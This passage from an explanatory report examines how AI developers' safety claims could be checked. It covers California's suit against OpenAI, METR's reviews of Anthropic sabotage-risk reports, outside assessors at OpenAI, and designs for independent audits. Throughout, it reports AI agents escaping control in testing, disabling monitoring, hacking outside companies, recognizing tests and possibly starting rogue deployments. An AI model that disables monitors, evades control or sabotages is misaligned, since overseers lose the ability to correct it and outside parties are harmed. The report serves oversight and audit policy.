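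Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents into other people's systems. He also claims that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits it made from them, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

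OpenAI replied that California's suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic said days after OpenAI's announcement that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Anthropic's incidents don't affect whether OpenAI misled anyone.

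Much of California's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cites OpenAI's findings that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. His office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In August, 15 other attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face hack, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported, but that order can't recover activity that OpenAI never recorded.

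A developer that kept poorer records would have given California less to sue over. If courts penalize companies mainly for what they disclose, other developers may look less hard for incidents. The state could reduce this incentive by seeking heavier penalties for concealment than for incidents reported promptly.

The requested fines may matter less than the other remedies. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one.

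### What a falsifiable certificate would say

A ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about catastrophic risk, as a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out. The state laws require summaries, so a developer can't stay completely silent, but it can still describe a risk as "low" without saying what would count as higher.

The table drafts more precise certificates for an imaginary Model X. The numbers are only illustrations.

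| | Capability claim | Safeguard claim | Conduct claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | With its filters off, Model X raises the share of novices who complete three named laboratory tasks by less than 10 percentage points | In March, the biology filter read every exchange on every route by which outsiders can reach Model X | In real work in March, Model X took unauthorized actions in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks |
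| Version | The exact build, with its software tools | The exact build and filter settings on each route | The exact build, with its permissions |
| Test conditions | Number and experience of participants, time allowed, help given | Full list of routes, traffic counts, harmless test messages sent daily | Staff reviewed 400,000 random tasks and caught 75 of 100 planted violations |
| Runs to disclose | Every trial and pilot, including abandoned ones | Every day's counts and failed test messages | Every violation found, and every sample set aside |
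| What would prove it false | A sound repeat trial with a clearly larger effect | One unlisted route or unread exchange | A recount that finds a higher rate |
| Expiry | New version, better tools or six months | New route or changed setting | New version or new kind of work |

The safeguard certificate is the easiest to check. To sign it, someone at Anthropic would have had to list the ways to access its models, and that list should have included the contractor platforms. The certificate has to specify the filter settings because the same model can be sold with different filters, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

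The conduct certificate gives a rate instead of the word "low". If staff find no real violations in 400,000 tasks but catch only three-quarters of the planted ones, their review is equivalent to a perfect review of about 300,000 tasks. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one violation per 100,000 tasks. This limit is too low if real sabotage is harder to spot than the planted kind.

A named officer should sign each certificate and record the checks behind it, such as who confirmed the list of routes and when. If the claim later proved false, a court could use that record to judge whether the officer had acted reasonably. New York requires companies to have a contact, but that person only has to receive the state's inquiries. Executives held personally responsible can face long prison sentences. The former head of Peanut Corporation of America received 28 years, though prosecutors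 had to prove that he knew about the contamination.

Even a precise certificate may not establish that a model is safe. An auditor could verify that novices using Model X improved by less than 10 points on three tasks. To conclude that Model X is therefore below the danger threshold for biological weapons, the developer would have to separately defend a judgment about other tasks and more skilled users.

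### Why failed runs have to be included

A self-reported pass means little if the developer could retest cheaply until it got one. Suppose a biology test wrongly clears 5% of dangerous models. If a developer repeats it on the same dangerous model, and each run is independent, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of runs

The chance of at least one pass is 64% after 20 runs and 90% after 45. If a run costs $10,000, the developer would spend $200,000 on average to get a pass. The antidepressant maker in the earlier example had to spend $50 million on each new trial.

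Exact repeats of an AI test often give similar results, so the formula may overstate the danger. But a developer can vary the wording of the questions, the software tools or the time allowed, then publish the setup in which the model did worst. Staff may do this because they honestly believe the high scores came from a faulty setup. For a capability claim, the certificate should display the highest score prominently, because someone who wants to build a weapon will use whatever setup works best.

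Developers can retrain a model after it fails a test of its behavior. A later pass may mean that the model improved, or that it learned to do well on that test. The certificate should therefore include the results of earlier versions and the results of a new test that nobody used in training.

Neither state law expressly requires AI developers to register tests in advance, as drug companies do with trials, or to list every run. Leaving out 19 failures could make a published pass misleading, and therefore illegal, but someone would have to discover the failures. Discovery would be much more likely if an outsider held a log with an entry made before each test started.

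### The case for relying on the developer

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else. Its staff can run unreleased versions with the filters off, read the training records and observe the models as they run. They can also act quickly. Anthropic cut off contractors' unauthorized access to its models within 90 minutes of learning about it, while California took almost four months to sue over the Hugging Face hack.

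A developer can fix the problems it finds, and it usually has more money to lose in a lawsuit than a small audit firm would. Making it liable for its claims gives the company with the most control over the risk a reason to investigate before it signs. The developer can also certify each new version without waiting for an auditor to become available. If the certificate makes specific claims, a false one would be easier to punish than a vague assurance in a system card.

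But liability deters a false statement only if someone could later prove it false. Like the factories and auditors in the earlier model, a developer that cares only about money weighs the chance and cost of exposure against the gain from a false claim. Suppose an honest statement would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. One $1 million penalty would not deter a false statement even if discovery were certain. For any company large enough to face that penalty under SB 53, it is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue. If lost customers, surrendered profits and other lawsuits raised the loss to $500 million, the chance of proof would still have to exceed 10% to deter the false statement.

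The safeguard claim could meet that condition, because traffic records or a single test message could prove it false. If the capability claim is false, that is less likely to be proven, because few outsiders can test a model with its filters off. The first convincing proof might be an attack, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay. If a developer certifies only that the risk of sabotage is "low", a court may be unable to show that the statement was false even after a model commits sabotage, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

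## What have outside evaluators been able to verify at AI companies?

Outside evaluators have verified that some of the companies' safety conclusions are reasonable, but they have checked few of the underlying facts. The company usually decides what evaluators can see and publish. Even so, evaluators have got Anthropic to correct an answer about how it trained a model, found a miscount in a survey, and concluded that a public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

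Most of this work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

An evaluator can check a company's facts, for example by asking for the raw results of a test. It can also check the company's reasoning, by taking the results as given and asking whether the conclusion follows. The FDA does both for a new drug. Its statisticians repeat the company's analysis, and its inspectors compare some of the data with hospital records.

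### The first sabotage review, October 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions, such as corrupting safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

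For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, all of which Anthropic shared. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for the company to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalized the model for writing about deception in its reasoning, which could teach it to leave such thoughts out.

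Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake about the company's own training, and Anthropic discovered it because an outsider asked a follow-up question.

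METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, who knew of nothing substantially different from Anthropic's answers.

One interview is very little evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer is false and would say so, interviewing one employee at random has a 10% chance of revealing it, and interviewing 15 has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If the company excludes everyone who knows, no number of interviews will reveal it.

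The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the public version. They mostly covered technical details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR compared the public and unredacted versions and judged the redactions reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, including estimates of the computing power used to build them, which METR could not directly verify. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

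METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that a model might pursue bad goals and recognize tests without writing about either. A draft of METR's review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some. METR mainly checked the report's reasoning, along with a few facts.

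### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic made a similar claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again gave METR the unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covers Anthropic's redactions in the public version.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment of the model had missed, and suspected there was more. It also worried that the model's ability to recognize tests had weakened the results. METR's review was again mostly a check of reasoning, but the missed misbehaviour was a factual finding about how sensitive Anthropic's tests were.

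METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is similar to monitoring a drug for injuries after it goes on sale. Such evidence is sensible to use, but it doesn't exist for a model that only the company's staff use, and a few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence against sabotage that would take months to have an effect.

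Anthropic revised its report during the process, so METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions. METR recommends the first review, which shows how good the company's argument was before outsiders helped improve it.

### Automated research, May 2026

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a harsher review than its previous one, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

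Much of the problem was the survey of 16 employees about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the total, as a "no".

METR also found that Anthropic's argument covered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but not the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, long before that.

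METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. A one-line certificate of METR's agreement would have been accurate, but it would have hidden the fact that Anthropic's own evidence was insufficient.

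This time, the report summarized non-public evidence, such as the survey and internal tests of research ability, and Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions. METR saw some of this evidence, partly through other projects, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. METR had checked facts and reasoning, and found fault with both.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

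Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself a threshold for this risk, which is when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to monitor its AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

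The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but it did not show how close the company was to its threshold or how unsure it was. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The evaluators agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, and they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

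METR found this understatement only because it had both versions. An outsider who checked every public number in the August report would have missed it.

### Eleven weeks of data, mostly redacted

The review came out of a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR studied Anthropic's training data, staffing figures, surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information in a few cases, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and worked from the company's records.

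Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main analysis, benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's subjective judgment was that roughly 80% of the speed-up was due to AI.

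Evaluators with access to staff could not rely on everything they were told. In informal polls, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone can set up an experiment 12 times faster and still wait just as long for the model to train.

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

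Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too. The second reason deserves some weight, because if rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing its causes could add to the danger. But readers can't tell which redactions were made for safety and which for commercial reasons.

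METR examined both facts and reasoning in more depth than before, though nearly all the facts came from Anthropic's own records. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers still can't check the conclusion themselves, but they can now trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable conclusion.

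### Four companies at once

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

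METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies could not veto the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

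However, until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the exercise without public notice. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would not know. Doctors who read only medical journals had the same problem with unpublished antidepressant trials.

METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on factories for their fees, METR takes no fees. But it does depend on AI companies for access, and they can decline to invite it back.

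Overall, METR judged that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change considerably within months, and tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

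### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had already published an investigation of the hack. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI in total and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

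On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The most detailed terms are those of Apollo Research, which will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not provoke subversion.
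- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, Mother Jones reports.

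Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week and the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If no logs exist and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company accountable. But it gives OpenAI the most control when records are missing, which is when an evaluator most needs to rely on employees' memories.

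The other three agreements are narrower or less detailed:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needs an agreed scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027.
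- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### The gap between the pledge and the agreements

Ordinary OpenAI employees can talk to any colleague and read the company's internal Slack messages, but the assessors have no access to Slack, and Apollo can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station's partner NPR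 that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. It linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

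Companies have some reason to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. METR's *Updates* report two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with full employee access to several AI companies would be a much more attractive target.

Security could justify making assessors work on OpenAI's premises and computers, but it is a weaker reason for limiting which employees they may talk to. The agreements clearly do not give assessors employee-like access. Assessors could still produce useful findings despite limits on interviews, because OpenAI's records contain many facts about how it trained a model.

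### Three dismissals

In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

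Balesni gave a similar account, saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three fired researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They believe OpenAI fired them for their safety work and that the dismissals have discouraged former colleagues from speaking up.

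OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also promised to keep working with outside assessors, and signed the four agreements the next month.

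OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers did, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. The effect on evaluators may be similar in either case. An employee who doesn't know why Korbak was fired can't be sure what is safe to tell METR. This uncertainty lowers the share of people in the interview calculation who both know about a problem and are willing to mention it. If that share falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50, the chance that 15 interviews will reveal the problem falls from 79% to 26%.

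### How much assurance these exercises give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that can be used to compare these exercises. At AAL-1, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular AI system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and covers more of the company's systems and procedures. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to reach at least AAL-1, and those with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon.

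The placements in the table are approximate, because the levels describe full audits and most of these exercises covered a single question.

| Exercise | What the evaluators checked | Who controlled publication | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Mostly reasoning, some facts | Anthropic could remove confidential information | AAL-1 |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Mostly reasoning | Anthropic redacted its own public report | AAL-1 |
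| Automated research review, May 2026 | Reasoning and some facts | Anthropic chose which evidence to publish | AAL-1 |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Both, in depth | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Close to AAL-2, on one question |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Both, across four companies | Companies could withhold their information or leave | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
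| Apollo at OpenAI, planned | Both, on four claims | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Close to AAL-2, if access is good |

None of the exercises comes near AAL-4. A company trying to deceive METR could have given it false records, and METR had few independent measurements to compare them with. METR can't rerun Anthropic's training the way the Gujarat researchers could return to a chimney and measure the smoke again.

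### What this means for the three sample claims

These exercises provide little evidence for the capability claim, that a model's biology skills are below a danger threshold. Anthropic's first sabotage report explicitly excluded helping novices make biological weapons. But METR's checklist would be useful here too. The checklist covered whether METR could get results from the model as good as the best that Anthropic had seen, and whether the model had abilities that appeared only with tools METR lacked. An evaluator who asked the same questions about biology could discover that a low score came from weak testing. A review like the one in May could also show that a developer's evidence was insufficient, but neither method could prove that the model lacked the skill.

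None of these exercises included the safeguard claim, that misuse filters run on all the traffic they should cover, though it is the easiest of the three claims to check. Anthropic's biology filters were off on the contractor platforms while METR did its first two sabotage reviews and most or all of its work for the Frontier Risk Report. In May, METR criticized the automated research section of the same risk report in which Anthropic had overlooked those platforms. METR was examining other risks, so it did not miss the gap through carelessness. OpenAI's new agreements would not cover such a gap either, because they focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use.

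Outsiders can test a safeguard directly when a company lets them. METR lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers tested the systems that monitor internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities in both. An evaluator with similar access could also test the misuse filters.

The conduct claim, that the risk of sabotage is very low, has received the most attention. Evaluators can check what a developer rewarded in training, whether its tests were good, and whether its argument is valid. Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is unusually easy to refute, because one recorded attempt would be enough. It is much harder to confirm, because some attempts may have left no record. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic that statements about finding no concerning incidents would be more convincing if the company put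 more effort into documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers.

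## How could independent audits of AI developers be organised?

Governments could license private firms to audit AI developers, make developers buy insurance so that insurers check them, have a common fund choose and pay the auditors, or require a government agency to approve each model before release. Some governments have begun to legislate without choosing clearly between these designs. Illinois will require audits from 2028, while California has written rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one.

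### Who has to undergo an audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have suitable experience and be given access to all necessary materials, but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

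Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says that the auditor also can't have a financial interest in the developer, and that the public must get a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the report too. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

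The auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. An auditor could catch a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms if the framework requires misuse filters on all outside traffic. But even a diligent auditor could report full compliance with a framework that sets the danger threshold for biology too high.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further. It would make the largest developers hire federally licensed auditors, who would report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January unless the current one passes it first.

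The White House is relying on its Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed it. The accord calls for each company to have technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or single testing method.

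On December 3 the White House announced dates for these steps. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. OpenAI may already have met the December deadline, because it linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to the Accord.

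The European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but it requires developers that sign it to get an independent assessment in certain situations, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025).

### Who may act as an auditor

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, anyone in California must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, registered auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

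SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The state will designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The legislature passed the bill in a much weaker form than first drafted, though some essays describe it as having failed. In the drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version gave companies with a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one gave them only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

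The rules on independence also became looser. A draft from late August barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The final text drops "financial" and lets the company pay the IVO at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

Newsom then moved the deadlines forward. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs officials to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and set up the registry by December 1, 2027. It also asks for recommendations on whether California should place IVOs inside developers' laboratories, have them verify the safety documents developers file, and require a "kill switch" for frontier models.

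A central concern of the resulting 85-page report, published in November, was that audits should not be just for show, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The four outside experts who advised on it recommend that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests and send the state their unredacted findings. Officials could order a model shut down immediately given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

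None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. It is less clear how hard he will push for compulsory audits.

Connecticut is trying a smaller version. A law from spring 2026 creates a pilot programme lasting several years, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). As in California, an audit would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has asked officials to study the idea.

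### Four designs

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What standard applies | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government's safety goals, with tests that the verifier designs | The verifier can refuse a certificate |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer picks an insurer, which assesses the risk | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's conditions | The insurer can charge more or refuse cover |
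| Pooled fund | The fund | All the developers, possibly with donors | Methods that the fund approves | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives someone the power |
| Government premarket review | The law names an agency | Taxes or industry fees | The agency's | The agency can keep the model off the market |

Governments can combine these approaches. California's experts favour licensed verifiers, but also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, as in Gujarat. They would also give officials a shutdown power, which no private verifier has.

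### Licensed verifiers and the rating agencies

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of California's four experts, calls the licensed design "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must pay these regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball, who has argued for a similar system, compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

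Supporters of competition among verifiers argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do and that detailed rules soon go out of date. A legislature could require that a model not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and let verifiers compete to find the best way to test for that. If a test became so easy that it no longer distinguished between models, a verifier could replace it without waiting for a new law.

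Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, also argues that having verifiers establish what a model can do, and elected officials decide what to do about it, would "insulate the facts" from "coercive choices". Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls this fanciful, because the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. Freedman's separation seems realistic for a safeguard claim, since the number of exchanges a filter missed does not depend on who is in office. It is much harder to maintain when a verifier has to judge whether the risk of sabotage is "low".

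Scholl's main objection is that the verifiers would behave like the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, just as it would license verifiers. But the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

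California's ban on fees that depend on the result would not remove the pressure on a verifier to pass the developer, because a verifier that fails the developer might still lose next year's contract.

The threat of losing a licence might help, but it works best on verifiers with many clients. Suppose each developer pays its verifier $10 million a year and will leave if refused a certificate, and revocation is the only penalty for a false one. A verifier with five such clients risks $50 million a year to keep $10 million, so it should stay honest if the chance of discovery is above 20%. A verifier with one client loses $10 million a year if it tells the truth, and the same amount if it lies and is caught, so it gains by lying unless discovery is certain. Many verifiers could be in that position because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

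Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That seems too pessimistic, because the state could repeat some of each verifier's tests and give more assignments to those whose findings held up. Verifiers would then compete for the state's approval instead of the developer's. This requires somebody who can repeat the tests, which is easier for a filter than for a claim about sabotage.

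Scholl also points out that an early version of Hadfield's proposal, written with Jack Clark of Anthropic, let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties. In Fathom's version, a verifier that finds a problem can do little except refuse to certify the developer, and so give up income.

### Insurers with money at stake

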